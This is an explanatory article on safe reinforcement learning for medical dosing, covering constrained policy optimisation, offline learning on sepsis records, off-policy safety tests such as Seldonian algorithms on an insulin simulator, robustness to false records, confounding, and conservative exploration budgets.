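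The experiments with CPO used simulated robots, which earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit. The method that adjusts a penalty weight during training usually finished within the limit but exceeded it along the way. With this method, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the penalty weight could. Starting with a weight of 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce return. Fixed penalties did worse on the four-legged robot. A weight of 1 led to enormous costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never earned any reward. Most of these comparisons measured the padded cost, which is the quantity CPO controls.

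Later methods changed how the update handles the limit. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) first improves reward, then moves to the closest policy that meets the limit. *CSPO* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Milosevic and colleagues that builds the limit into the measure of distance between policies, so updates become more conservative as the policy approaches the limit. That method still needs a recovery step for when the policy exceeds the limit.

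### Violations that cancel out

Theorists measure safety during learning by adding up violations over $K$ rounds, and there are two ways to do the sum:

$$V_{\text{weak}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big), \qquad V_{\text{strong}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - d\big)$$

The weak sum lets a cautious round offset a harmful one, even though the caution does not help the patients in the harmful round. In the hospital example, each cycle of three rounds contributes +0.10, −0.05 and −0.05, which add up to zero. After 304 rounds of 100 patients, the weak sum corresponds to 25 people harmed beyond the limit. The strong sum corresponds to 1,030, because it counts the excess from every aggressive round.

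Regret can cancel out in the same way. The aggressive treatment earns 2.67 more than the best policy that respects the limit, so an aggressive round has negative regret. This offsets two cautious rounds, which each earn 1.33 less than that policy. An algorithm can therefore have zero total regret and zero total violation over these three rounds, even though the aggressive round broke the limit and the cautious rounds earned less than they could have within it.

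*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) drew attention to these "error cancellations" and could prove only the weak guarantee for its algorithms based on Lagrange multipliers. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024) notes that a guarantee on the strong sums implies one on the weak sums, but not vice versa.

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) later proved, in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, that strong regret and strong violation need grow only in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. At that rate, a hundred times as many rounds brings about ten times as much total violation, so the average per round falls about tenfold. Their algorithm must solve a full planning problem each time it changes the penalty for violations (the Lagrange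 multiplier). Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, gave the first such proof for algorithms that adjust the policy and the penalty together. They added a regularising term that stops the two from oscillating as they do in the table. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) then reached the $\sqrt{K}$ rate with this kind of algorithm.

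These proofs apply to problems small enough to list every state in a table. The constants can also be very large. The regret bound in the last of these papers includes the cube of the number of steps in an episode. If an episode is one day, that cube is 27 for a system that makes one decision at each of three meals, but about 24 million for an insulin pump that acts every five minutes.

A total that grows with $\sqrt{K}$ is also greater than zero. An algorithm that starts with no information cannot stay within the limit from the first patient, because it can discover that a treatment harms 20% of people only by giving it. It needs to start with either a policy already known to be safe or records of earlier patients' outcomes.

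### Learning from stored records

In offline learning, software trains on existing records, such as a hospital's records of past treatments. It takes no new actions during training, so a violation at that stage harms nobody. The finished policy can still cause harm if it recommends treatments that clinicians rarely or never gave.

Much of this research concerns sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treat its severe form with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They change vasopressor doses gradually because a sudden decrease can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden increase can push it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm.

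In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) checked whether a learned policy followed this practice. They adapted an earlier algorithm and trained it on MIMIC-III, a public database of US intensive care records. The policy chose among five levels of each drug, and its inputs did not include the change from the previous vasopressor dose. Clinicians had made the largest possible jump, between no vasopressor and the top level in one step, for 2.6% of the 2,160 test patients. The learned policy would have made it for 35%.

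Jia and colleagues then added the dose change to the inputs and a penalty for changes above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The share of patients with the largest jump fell to 7.87%, still three times the clinicians' rate. The policy's estimated value fell from 10.9 to 8.07, compared with 7.16 for the clinicians, which removed about three-quarters of the apparent improvement over the clinicians. Based on the typical dose at each level, a jump from the lowest non-zero level to the highest is 0.746, just too small to be penalized. Even so, Jia and colleagues report that doses became much smoother overall.

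Two years later the York researchers and a group at Imperial College London started from a list of clinical hazards. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, examined the AI Clinician, an earlier Imperial system that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses. With expert clinicians, they defined four dangerous decisions:

- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure
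- giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume
- giving the maximum fluid dose to a patient who already has too much fluid

Clinicians had made a dangerous decision at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records, and the original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079. Festor and colleagues retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each dangerous decision, and the number fell to 18,929. That was 12% below the clinicians but only 6% below the original system. They set the size of the penalty by trial and error, which an adjustable penalty would automate.

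Festor and colleagues concluded that the usual trade-off between safety and performance was "not really apparent here", because the estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90, while the clinicians' value was near 0. Jia and colleagues' results suggest that there is a trade-off. Neither estimate came from treating patients, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are imperfect. Some clinicians had good reasons for decisions labelled dangerous, such as keeping blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages, and some patients with untreated low blood pressure were probably at the end of life.

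Both teams used penalties. Yan, Shen and colleagues set explicit limits in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (NeurIPS 2025). They used 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour steps. Their measure of harm reflected blood oxygen below 92% and urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour, a sign of failing kidneys. The reward was higher when a standard organ failure score was lower.

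They also limited how often the policy may reach combinations of patient state and treatment that the records don't cover. A classifier, which they call a guardian, marks each combination as familiar or unfamiliar, and CPO treats unfamiliarity as another cost. Restricting treatments alone would not be enough because, as Yan and colleagues explain in their conference slides, a familiar treatment can still lead to an unfamiliar state. For example, several ordinary doses of fluid in a row might add up to a total that no patient in the records received.

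CPO performed much better with the guardian. With limits on oxygen and urine but no guardian, it earned an average reward of 7.7, compared with 73.5 for the clinicians, and its doses almost never resembled theirs. With the guardian, it earned 111, and 55% of its doses were close to the clinicians'. Estimated mortality was 1.38%, compared with 6.32% for standard care.

That mortality figure may be unreliable because the researchers trained and tested the policy on simulated patients, using two simulators of the same kind built from the same database. Each simulator predicted what would happen to a patient next from the most similar past cases. A policy can look good in both by exploiting mistakes they share.

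Yan and colleagues also guarantee that if CPO uses limits tight enough to allow for the model's errors, the policy meets the true limits with probability at least $1 - 2\beta - 4\delta$. Here $\beta$ is the accepted chance of entering unfamiliar situations over a set number of steps, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that an estimate fails. If both are 5%, the policy has at least a 70% chance of meeting the true limits.

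The formula for the amount of data looks wrong as printed. For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.01, it gives 13 records, which is implausibly few when each patient has 13 features. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for estimated proportions, would give about 15,000. The experiments also used a simpler guardian than the one in the proof.

### When the estimate of harm is wrong

All these methods depend on an estimate of harm. Suppose the hospital's algorithm estimates that the aggressive treatment harms 12% of patients, when it actually harms 20%. The algorithm would calculate that it can give the treatment to 71% of patients and stay at the 10% limit, but the true rate of harm would be 15.7%. If it instead overestimates the harm at 40%, it gives the treatment to only 14% of patients, and the average reward falls to 6.57, from 7.33 with the correct estimate.

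Underestimates are the more serious problem, because an algorithm that searches for high reward within a limit will favour actions that look safer than they are. Many systems estimate future cost with a safety critic, a neural network trained on past steps. Harm is usually rare, so the critic has few examples to learn from. Some designers push its estimates upwards to guard against underestimates, but this can make every action look almost equally dangerous. The estimates then don't show which way to change the policy to reduce harm.

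*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026), a short paper at the AAMAS conference, raises the critic's cost estimates mainly where the critic is uncertain, and more strongly where predicted cost is above average. The method measures uncertainty by how much a single example would change the critic. For the most uncertain examples, it also fills in estimates from similar cases where the critic is more confident.

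In a simulated driving task, they compared the slope of each critic's estimates with that of the true cost, because the slope guides the policy. The error was 0.58 for an ordinary critic, 1.95 for one with estimates raised everywhere, and 0.10 for theirs. The critic with raised estimates was the best of the three at separating safe from unsafe areas, but its slopes were a poor guide for improving the policy.

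The effect on harm was smaller. Bethell and colleagues' headline figure is about 40% fewer violations, but on the task for which they report a drop of nearly 40%, they compare their method with software that had no safety critic. An ordinary critic did about as well on that task, with an average cost of 5.96 against the new method's 6.01, though it earned less reward. On four of the six tasks, the new method's average cost was still above the task's listed threshold. All the tasks were simulations, in which researchers can calculate the true cost and measure the critic's error, whereas a hospital could measure that error only by counting the patients who were harmed.

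## How can a new policy be tested before it replaces the old one?

Before its release, a new policy has no outcomes to count, but its makers usually have records from the old policy. Off-policy evaluation uses those records to estimate how similar people would have fared under the new one. A safety test, which allows for chance, is then used to determine whether the new policy may replace the old one. This works well when the old policy varied its actions at random with known probabilities and each record holds only a few decisions. Hospital records have neither property, which is a large part of why researchers have argued since 2018 about whether software can treat sepsis better than doctors.

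### Reweighting the old records

Suppose an insulin calculator meets the same breakfast 100 times. It picks the dose at random, giving 7 units on 80 mornings and 6 units on 20. The average reward turns out to be 0.2 after 7 units and 0.4 after 6. A proposed policy would give 6 units 60% of the time. To estimate its reward, an analyst counts each 6-unit breakfast three times, because the new policy is three times as likely to choose that dose, and each 7-unit breakfast half a time:

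$$\frac{80 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \;+\; 20 \times 3 \times 0.4}{100} = 0.32$$

The old policy earned 0.24, so the new one looks better, and no patient has had to try it.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. When a record contains several decisions, its weight is the product of the ratios for each of them:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}{\pi_0(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}$$

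Here $\pi_0$ is the old policy, $\pi$ is the new one, $n$ is the number of records, $G_i$ is the return in record $i$, and $s_t^i$ and $a_t^i$ are the state and action at step $t$ of that record. Replacing the return with total cost gives an estimate of harm. The estimate is right on average, as long as the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

If the old policy never gave 5 units at breakfast, the data contain no such breakfasts to reweight, and the formula in effect scores them as zero. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, scale returns to between 0 and 1 and note that the estimated return is then too low, which errs on the side of caution. But when the formula estimates harm instead of return, a zero means no harm, so the missing data can make a dangerous policy look safe.

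The multiplication causes trouble in long records. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to choose each of 20 recorded actions, the record's weight is $1.5^{20}$, so one patient counts as about 3,325. Even a modest difference between the policies can matter. If the old policy chooses the first of two doses 40% of the time at every step, and the new one chooses it 60% of the time, then by a standard rule of thumb 1,000 records of 20 decisions carry about as much information on the new policy as 46 records collected under it. With 40 decisions per record, they carry about as much as two. Twenty decisions is roughly a week of mealtime doses, or a little over three days in intensive care at one decision every four hours.

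A policy that always recommends one particular dose is even harder to evaluate, because any record in which the doctor gave a different dose gets a weight of zero. If doctors agreed with the policy half the time at each step, about one 20-step record in a million would match the policy at every step.

Analysts have two common ways to make the estimate more stable. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which keeps the estimate within the range of returns that actually occurred but usually introduces some bias. One record can still dominate. If one patient's record has a weight of 3,325 and the other 999 weights add up to 1,000, that patient determines 77% of the estimate. Fitted Q evaluation uses no weights and instead trains a model to predict the return that would follow each action if the new policy took over from there. The estimate is only as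 good as the model, which has little data for situations that are rare in the records.

### One candidate, one test

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh built a rule for releasing updates on top of these estimates:

1. Set aside a fifth of the records for training and the rest for testing.
2. Use the training records to choose one candidate policy that should earn a high return and pass the test.
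3. On the test records, calculate a limit that the candidate's true performance will clear with, say, 95% confidence.
4. Release the candidate if that limit is above the required level. Otherwise return "no solution found" and keep the old policy.

The split matters because a search through many policies finds ones that score well by chance. If a test wrongly passes a bad policy 5% of the time, trying two bad policies on the same records can raise the chance of passing at least one to 10%. With 20 bad policies and independent tests, that chance would be 64%. A team also loses the 5% error rate if it adjusts a rejected candidate by hand and retests it on the same records.

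With few training records, the search tends to pick a candidate that looks excellent and then fails the test. The 2015 algorithm can guard against this by blending the candidate with the old policy. Blending also limits how large the weights get. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to choose the action taken at each of 20 steps, the weight is 3,325. A blend with 10% of the new policy is only 1.05 times as likely to choose each action, which reduces the weight to 2.7. However, the patient then gets a policy only slightly different from the old one.

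In *Science*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the approach to any measure of harm that a user can calculate from a record. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $D$ is the data, $a$ is the algorithm, $a(D)$ is the policy it returns, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. The function $g$ measures harm relative to what is allowed, so a value above zero means too much. For the insulin calculator, $g$ can be the average cost under the new policy minus the average cost under the old one. "No solution found" counts as safe, because nothing changes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses the same split, candidate and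 test in training language models on people's judgements of their answers.

In the guarantee, only the data $D$ is random. If many clinics each collected their own records and ran the algorithm with $\delta$ set to 5%, on average at most 5% of them would get a policy more harmful than the one they had. The guarantee does not mean that each patient has a 95% chance of avoiding harm.

Even with a 95% safety guarantee, a released policy can have much less than a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose 1,000 clinics run the algorithm, and in 900 of them the candidate policy would increase harm. The test wrongly passes 5% of those, or 45. If it also passes half of the 100 good candidates, the clinics release 95 new policies, 45 of them harmful. Only 4.5% of all the clinics release a harmful policy, so the guarantee holds, but almost half of the released policies are worse than the ones they replaced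 because most of the candidates were harmful.

Any flaw in $g$ also carries over to the guarantee, including the weaknesses of averages described earlier. The calculation assumes that future patients will resemble past ones, and Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh say that their guarantees are only approximate where this fails. A system that updates every month also runs the 5% risk every month, so it needs further safeguards.

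### How much data a test needs

The simplest case is one in which patients have already used the policy, so no weights are needed. Let the daily cost be a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of the day that a patient spends with low glucose. Hoeffding's inequality, which Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, use in their safety tests, gives an upper limit on the true average $\mu$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

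$$\mu \le \bar C + b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\bar C$ is the observed average over $n$ independent days and $b$ is the largest value that a single day can contribute, here 1. For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.05, $n$ has to be about 600.

Even with 20 months of data, the margin is 5 per cent of a day, or 72 minutes. That is large, given that the three policies compared earlier averaged between 14 and 75 minutes of low glucose a day. Halving the margin takes four times as much data, so a margin of 10 minutes would need about 31,000 days, or 85 years.

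Importance weights greatly increase the number of records needed, because $b$ becomes the largest possible weight. If a day has three meals and each can contribute a ratio of 3, the largest weight is 27, and a margin of 0.05 requires about 437,000 days of records. For the weight of 3,325, the same margin requires 6.6 billion records. The 2015 paper uses a sharper inequality than Hoeffding's, but all such inequalities have to allow for the rare record with an enormous weight.

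Researchers therefore often use Student's t-test, which relies on the variation in the data instead of the worst conceivable case. If the daily time spent low has a standard deviation of 40 minutes, about 46 days of data give a margin of 10 minutes. The t-test assumes that the average follows a bell curve. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such assumptions "semi-safe" in the 2015 paper and "quasi-Seldonian" in the 2019 one.

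The assumption can be unsafe. In the 2015 paper, Thomas and colleagues compared three methods on samples of 20 to 2,000 from a skewed distribution, with 100,000 trials. Their own inequality never gave a wrong limit. The t-test's error rate was below the permitted 5% on small samples and approached it as samples grew, while a method based on resampling the data stayed near 5%. But they sought a lower limit on a quantity that is occasionally very large. For an upper limit on harm that is usually zero and occasionally severe, the long tail is on the same side as the limit, and a t-test tends to be too optimistic. If a patient has one coma a year, a 46-day sample will probably contain none, and the t-test will then set the upper limit at zero because the sample has no variation.

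Rare events are better assessed by counting them. If no event occurs in $n$ independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events. Showing that severe hypoglycaemia follows fewer than 1 in 1,000 doses therefore takes about 3,000 doses without a case, or about 4,700 with one case. A policy well within the limit can still fail this test. If its true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, the chance of 3,000 doses without a case is only 22%.

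Those 3,000 doses have to come from the new policy. Old records can replace them only if the records are weighted, which brings back the earlier problem. One patient eating three meals a day would take almost three years to provide 3,000 doses. A thousand patients could provide them in a day, but the result would be an average across all the patients.

### An insulin calculator that waits for evidence

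Thomas, da Silva and colleagues tested their approach on a mealtime insulin calculator, using a simulator that the FDA accepts in place of animal trials. The calculator uses the standard formula without its allowance for earlier doses, and has one setting for carbohydrate and one for the correction. A doctor specifies a range for each setting, and the software draws both settings at random from those ranges each simulated day. Because the software makes only one choice a day, each record's weight is a single ratio rather than a product of several.

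The algorithm considered 27 candidates, each a narrower pair of ranges covering a quarter of the doctor's original area. Since the draws were uniform, the researchers could evaluate a candidate mostly from the days when the settings fell inside its ranges, about one day in four. They refined those estimates with an imperfect model of a similar patient. Because the candidates were few and fixed in advance, the researchers could divide the 5% allowance for error among the 27 candidates and the baseline and apply a much stricter t-test to each, instead of splitting the data. The algorithm then picked the candidate with the highest predicted return among those that passed.

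Their measure of low blood sugar was the squared distance below 108 mg/dL, averaged over the day, so a reading of 50 counted about 53 times as much as a reading of 100. They ran 200 trials for each amount of data, from five days to a year. The algorithm found an improvement in some trials after one month and in every trial after five. It never released a policy that increased low blood sugar.

The comparison algorithm chose the candidate policy with the best predicted return, which already penalised low glucose twice as heavily as high glucose. It always changed the policy, and with little data it often made low blood sugar worse. By about 75 days, it did so in no more than 5% of trials. The Seldonian algorithm began to release policies frequently at around the same point, so the test added little delay in this experiment.

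By the $3/n$ rule, no failures in 200 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. Without the model that refined the estimates, some updates increased low blood sugar, though well under 5% of them did. The main results come from one virtual adult, but the researchers report that the approach also worked for all ten adults in the simulator. The doctor's range included settings that caused frequent low blood sugar, so it doesn't explain the good result. It also exposed the simulated patient to danger, because producing the data took between one and five months on settings drawn randomly from that range.

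Time with high blood sugar went up. Within the ranges the doctor had set, any change that reduced this patient's lows increased the highs, and nobody had put a limit on highs. The researchers say the algorithm did what they had asked of it. They are right, but this is the usual problem with measuring only one harm, since an algorithm can reduce that harm while increasing another.

A later tutorial, the Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* of diabetes treatment, shows how easily the search for a candidate goes wrong. The developers first let the software choose ranges of any size, and it shrank them until they contained only a few days of data. Penalising small ranges didn't fully solve the problem, so the developers fixed the area at a third of the original. They also generated 2,500 simulated days for the algorithm to learn from, equivalent to nearly seven years of data from one patient.

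### When some of the records are wrong

All of this assumes that the records are accurate. Ozisik and Thomas studied how many false records it would take for a worse policy to pass the test. They started with 1,500 records from a simulated insulin calculator and a new policy whose true return was 0.145, compared with 0.218 for the old one. They then added the most damaging records they could construct, which paired settings that the new policy strongly favoured with a perfect outcome.

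Forty-nine such records, or 3.2% of the total, were enough with ordinary importance sampling, and one was enough with weighted importance sampling. Ozisik and Thomas compare the 49 records to a morning's data from a wrongly configured insulin pump. That comparison slightly overstates the threat, since accidental errors would rarely all point in the most harmful direction. But a single mistyped record could plausibly have a huge weight.

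Their repair, an algorithm called Panacea, caps the weights. The user states how many records might be false, $k$, and how far they may be allowed to shift the estimate, $\alpha$. For ordinary importance sampling the cap is

$$c = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} - \sqrt{\dfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}} + \dfrac{k}{n+k}}$$

With 1,500 good records, 95% confidence and an allowed shift of 0.1, guarding against one false record requires capping weights at about 148, and guarding against 49 requires capping them at about 3. In the insulin simulation, ordinary importance sampling with the same allowed shift withstood every number of false records tested, up to about 150. With an allowed shift of 0.01, weighted importance sampling took 65 false records to defeat instead of one. With an allowed shift of 1, it still took only one, so capping the weights works only if the user chooses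 a sensible allowed shift.

The cap treats false records and unusual true ones the same way. With ordinary importance sampling and returns between 0 and 1, capping can lower a policy's estimated return but never raise it, so the test rejects more good policies. The user also has to know roughly how many records are wrong, and a hospital with that information might already have corrected them.

### Changing only what the records cover

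A Seldonian test accepts or rejects a whole policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead describes a learning algorithm that keeps to the old policy wherever data are scarce. The algorithm counts how often each action occurs in each state. If the count falls below a threshold, the new policy must choose that action in that state with the same probability as the old policy.

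Suppose that in one situation the records contain 300 doses of 7 units, 90 of 8 units and 10 of 6 units. With a threshold of 50, the new policy must keep giving 6 units 2.5% of the time, however good or bad those ten results look. It can move the other 97.5% to whichever of the two common doses has the higher estimated return. The threshold is a compromise, because Hoeffding's inequality still gives a margin of error of 0.17 after 50 cases, on an outcome between 0 and 1, but a much higher threshold would let the new policy change very little.

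Satija, Thomas and colleagues extended the method to several measures in *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) and tested it on sepsis records, among other tasks. The new policy must do at least as well as the old one on each measure, so a gain on one can't offset a loss on another. In the insulin experiment, this rule would have blocked the rise in high blood sugar. It would probably have blocked every other change too, because that patient could only have fewer lows by having more highs.

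Decision Points RL, from Sharma, Benac and colleagues' *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024), changes usual practice only in states that occur often in the records and in which some well-documented action appears better. These states are the decision points. The paper's proof concerns only these points, so its limits on error don't grow with the total number of states and actions, which is enormous in medicine. The method doesn't help patients with the rarest conditions, whose doctors may most want advice.

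All three methods treat a large number of cases as good evidence. That is reasonable when the old policy chose its actions at random or for reasons in the records, but doctors often act on things that nobody wrote down.

### The argument over sepsis

Sepsis became the standard test for these methods because intensive care units record so much data. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) uses it as a running example, with death within 90 days as the outcome. In the same year, Komorowski and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician, whose dangerous recommendations Festor and colleagues later tried to reduce. Komorowski's team used weighted importance sampling to estimate that the system's doses would have saved lives. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) describes what followed, including later teams' claims of improvements of 10 percentage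 points and 32%.

In 2019, Jeter and colleagues questioned whether the AI Clinician had learned an optimal strategy and examined its recommendations for individual patients. Another paper that year listed seven pitfalls in evaluating such systems, including a badly chosen estimator and too little attention to confounding.

One problem is poor overlap between what doctors did and what the software would do. The AI Clinician chooses among 25 combinations of doses, and doctors use some of them very rarely. Nambiar and colleagues (2023) found imbalances between actions of up to 6,400 to 1. That alone is enough to make importance sampling unreliable, according to *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*. Analysts also have to estimate how likely doctors were to choose each combination, using the same records. If each estimate is 10% too high, the weight of a 20-step record comes out nearly seven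 times too small.

The results also depend on technical choices in the study design. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that sepsis policies changed significantly with the inputs, the length of the time step, the reward and the random seed. *Position* (2024), a critical reassessment of the field, describes more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. Under some rewards and evaluation methods, policies that acted at random scored better than the learned ones. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun, 2026) got the best overall results with steps of one or two hours instead of the conventional four. Shorter steps may suit a fast-moving illness, but they put more decisions into each record, which makes importance sampling harder.

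More data and better estimators can ease those difficulties. They can't fix hidden confounding, which arises when something missing from the records influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose a drug helps everyone, and doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients:

| | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
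| Mild illness | 100 | 4 (4%) | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 364 (36.4%) | 1,000 | 95 (9.5%) |

If the records leave out severity, importance sampling estimates that 9.5% of patients would die under a policy of never giving the drug. The true figure is 27.5%, compared with 23% under the doctors' current practice. A safety test based on this estimate would pass the policy with great confidence. Adding a million more records would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate near 9.5%.

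Real records contain a lot of information about severity, so the bias is usually smaller than this, but nobody can measure what is missing. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) gives an example. Doctors sometimes withdraw vasopressors because a dying patient is moving to comfort care, but the records have no label for this. The data then show a falling dose followed by a death that the dose did not cause. A policy that accurately imitates these records might lower vasopressors as blood pressure falls. The paper proposes auditing a policy by altering a patient's vital signs and checking whether its recommendations change as clinical guidelines say they should. This audit can expose the error, but it can't show how many patients would live under the policy.

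*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* examines what it calls reward-embedded confounding in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. When the reward is survival or recovery, it partly reflects how ill the patients were to begin with. An algorithm can then raise its score by choosing the treatments that doctors give to healthier patients.

Records can omit treatments as well as the reasons for them. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) allows for hidden actions in an analysis of 500 intensive care stays of 20 steps each. It estimates a total organ failure score, where lower is better, of 62.1 if every patient always gets intravenous fluid and 68.6 if none ever does. The 95% interval for the first figure is narrow (60.2 to 64.0), but it covers only chance variation. It would be a poor reason to give every patient fluid, because it assumes that the paper's account of the hidden actions is correct.

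*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) keeps 500 patients out of all training, and trains the models that score its policies separately from the model that helped select them. This removes one way for a scoring model's errors to inflate a policy's score. The scores still come from retrospective records, so hidden confounding remains possible, and only a prospective trial could settle whether patients do better.

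Hidden influences on past decisions are easier to rule out when the system generates its own data. An insulin calculator that draws its settings at random can log the probability of each choice and every input behind it, so nothing unrecorded influences the dose it suggests. This advantage weakens when people don't follow the suggestions. If patients take less insulin than advised whenever they feel unwell, and the app records only its own advice, the records omit a reason that affected both the dose and the outcome.

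## How can a system try new actions without doing harm?

Random doses give clean evidence but put patients at risk. An untried insulin dose may work better than the usual one, but if it is too high, the patient who tries it gets hypoglycaemia. The experiments may benefit a patient more than they harm her if she uses the same dose calculator for years, but when a patient needs only one treatment, what the doctors learn from it helps only later patients.

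Computer scientists have tried limiting the total loss from experiments and keeping each experiment close to settings that already work. Doctors who test new drugs faced this problem much earlier and have their own rules for choosing the next patient's dose.

### A budget for experiments

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its web page but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. An ordinary bandit algorithm could lose much more than that in its first weeks. Wu and colleagues therefore add a limit that must hold after every decision $t$:

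$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{a_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t$$

Here $\mu_{a_s}$ is the average reward of the action chosen at step $s$, $\mu_0$ is the average reward of the baseline action, and $\alpha$ is the share of reward the system may give up.

The difference between the two sides works as a budget. A baseline decision earns $\mu_0$ when the limit requires only $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$, so it adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget. An untried action may earn nothing, which would take $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$ out. To afford one trial, the system must first make

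$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\mu_0}{\alpha\mu_0} = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

baseline decisions. That is nine if $\alpha$ is 0.10 and 99 if $\alpha$ is 0.01. For a calculator that doses three meals a day, it means three days of ordinary doses before one experiment, or 33 days.

The calculation assumes that no action earns less than zero, but the insulin calculator's reward can be negative because low readings lose points. If a bad trial could lose as much as a baseline decision earns, an $\alpha$ of 0.10 would require 19 baseline decisions instead of nine.

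Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, keeps a range of plausible average rewards for each action. It proposes the action whose range has the highest upper end, as the standard UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm would. It then adds up the lower ends of the ranges for every action taken so far, plus the proposed one. If that pessimistic total meets the limit, the algorithm tries the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the baseline action. As data accumulate, each trial needs fewer baseline decisions to offset its possible losses. Once the algorithm is confident that an action earns at least 80% of the baseline reward, one baseline decision is enough to allow another try when $\alpha$ is 0.10.

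With high probability the limit holds throughout, and the regret after $n$ decisions with $K$ alternative actions is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

where $L$ grows only logarithmically with $n$. An ordinary bandit algorithm also has the square-root term. The other term is the price of safety, and it barely grows with time. Take four alternatives, $\mu_0 = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.10$, and leave out $L$ and the constants. After a million decisions, the ordinary part is 2,000 and the safety part is 80. A busy website would hardly notice. But a patient makes only about 1,100 mealtime decisions a year, which gives 66 for the ordinary part and 80 for the safety part. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the safety part is 800. These numbers show how the terms compare and don't predict anyone's actual loss.

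Wu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Taking only baseline actions until the savings cover any later loss is the obvious alternative, but it does worse because it multiplies the ordinary regret instead of adding to it. These results assume that each action's average reward stays the same. If the alternatives' rewards can change arbitrarily, the safety term in their bound depends on $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, which is 400 in this example instead of 20. They did not know whether a better algorithm would avoid this increase.

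A company can reasonably add up its revenue across customers, since a dollar gained from one makes up for a dollar lost on another. Adding up patients' results has the same weakness as limiting average harm, because one patient's good result doesn't make up for another's bad one. The budget also counts average rewards instead of the rewards actually received. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards received, but assumes for its analysis that the baseline always earns the same known amount, which is rarely true of an insulin dose.

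### Experiments with lasting effects

In a bandit problem, a system can return to the baseline after a bad choice and immediately earn its usual reward. Patients don't recover that fast, so if an experimental breakfast dose leaves too much insulin in the body, the system may earn less reward than normal from the usual lunch dose and fail to rebuild the budget.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends the budget to MDPs. Before each episode of many steps, its algorithm uses the data so far to work out a range of plausible models of the environment, and finds the policy that would earn the most reward under the most favourable one. It then recalculates that policy's reward under the least favourable model and adds similarly pessimistic estimates for the policies it ran before. If the total meets the limit, it runs the new policy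 for the episode. Otherwise it runs the baseline, and it still learns because data from the baseline also narrow the range of models.

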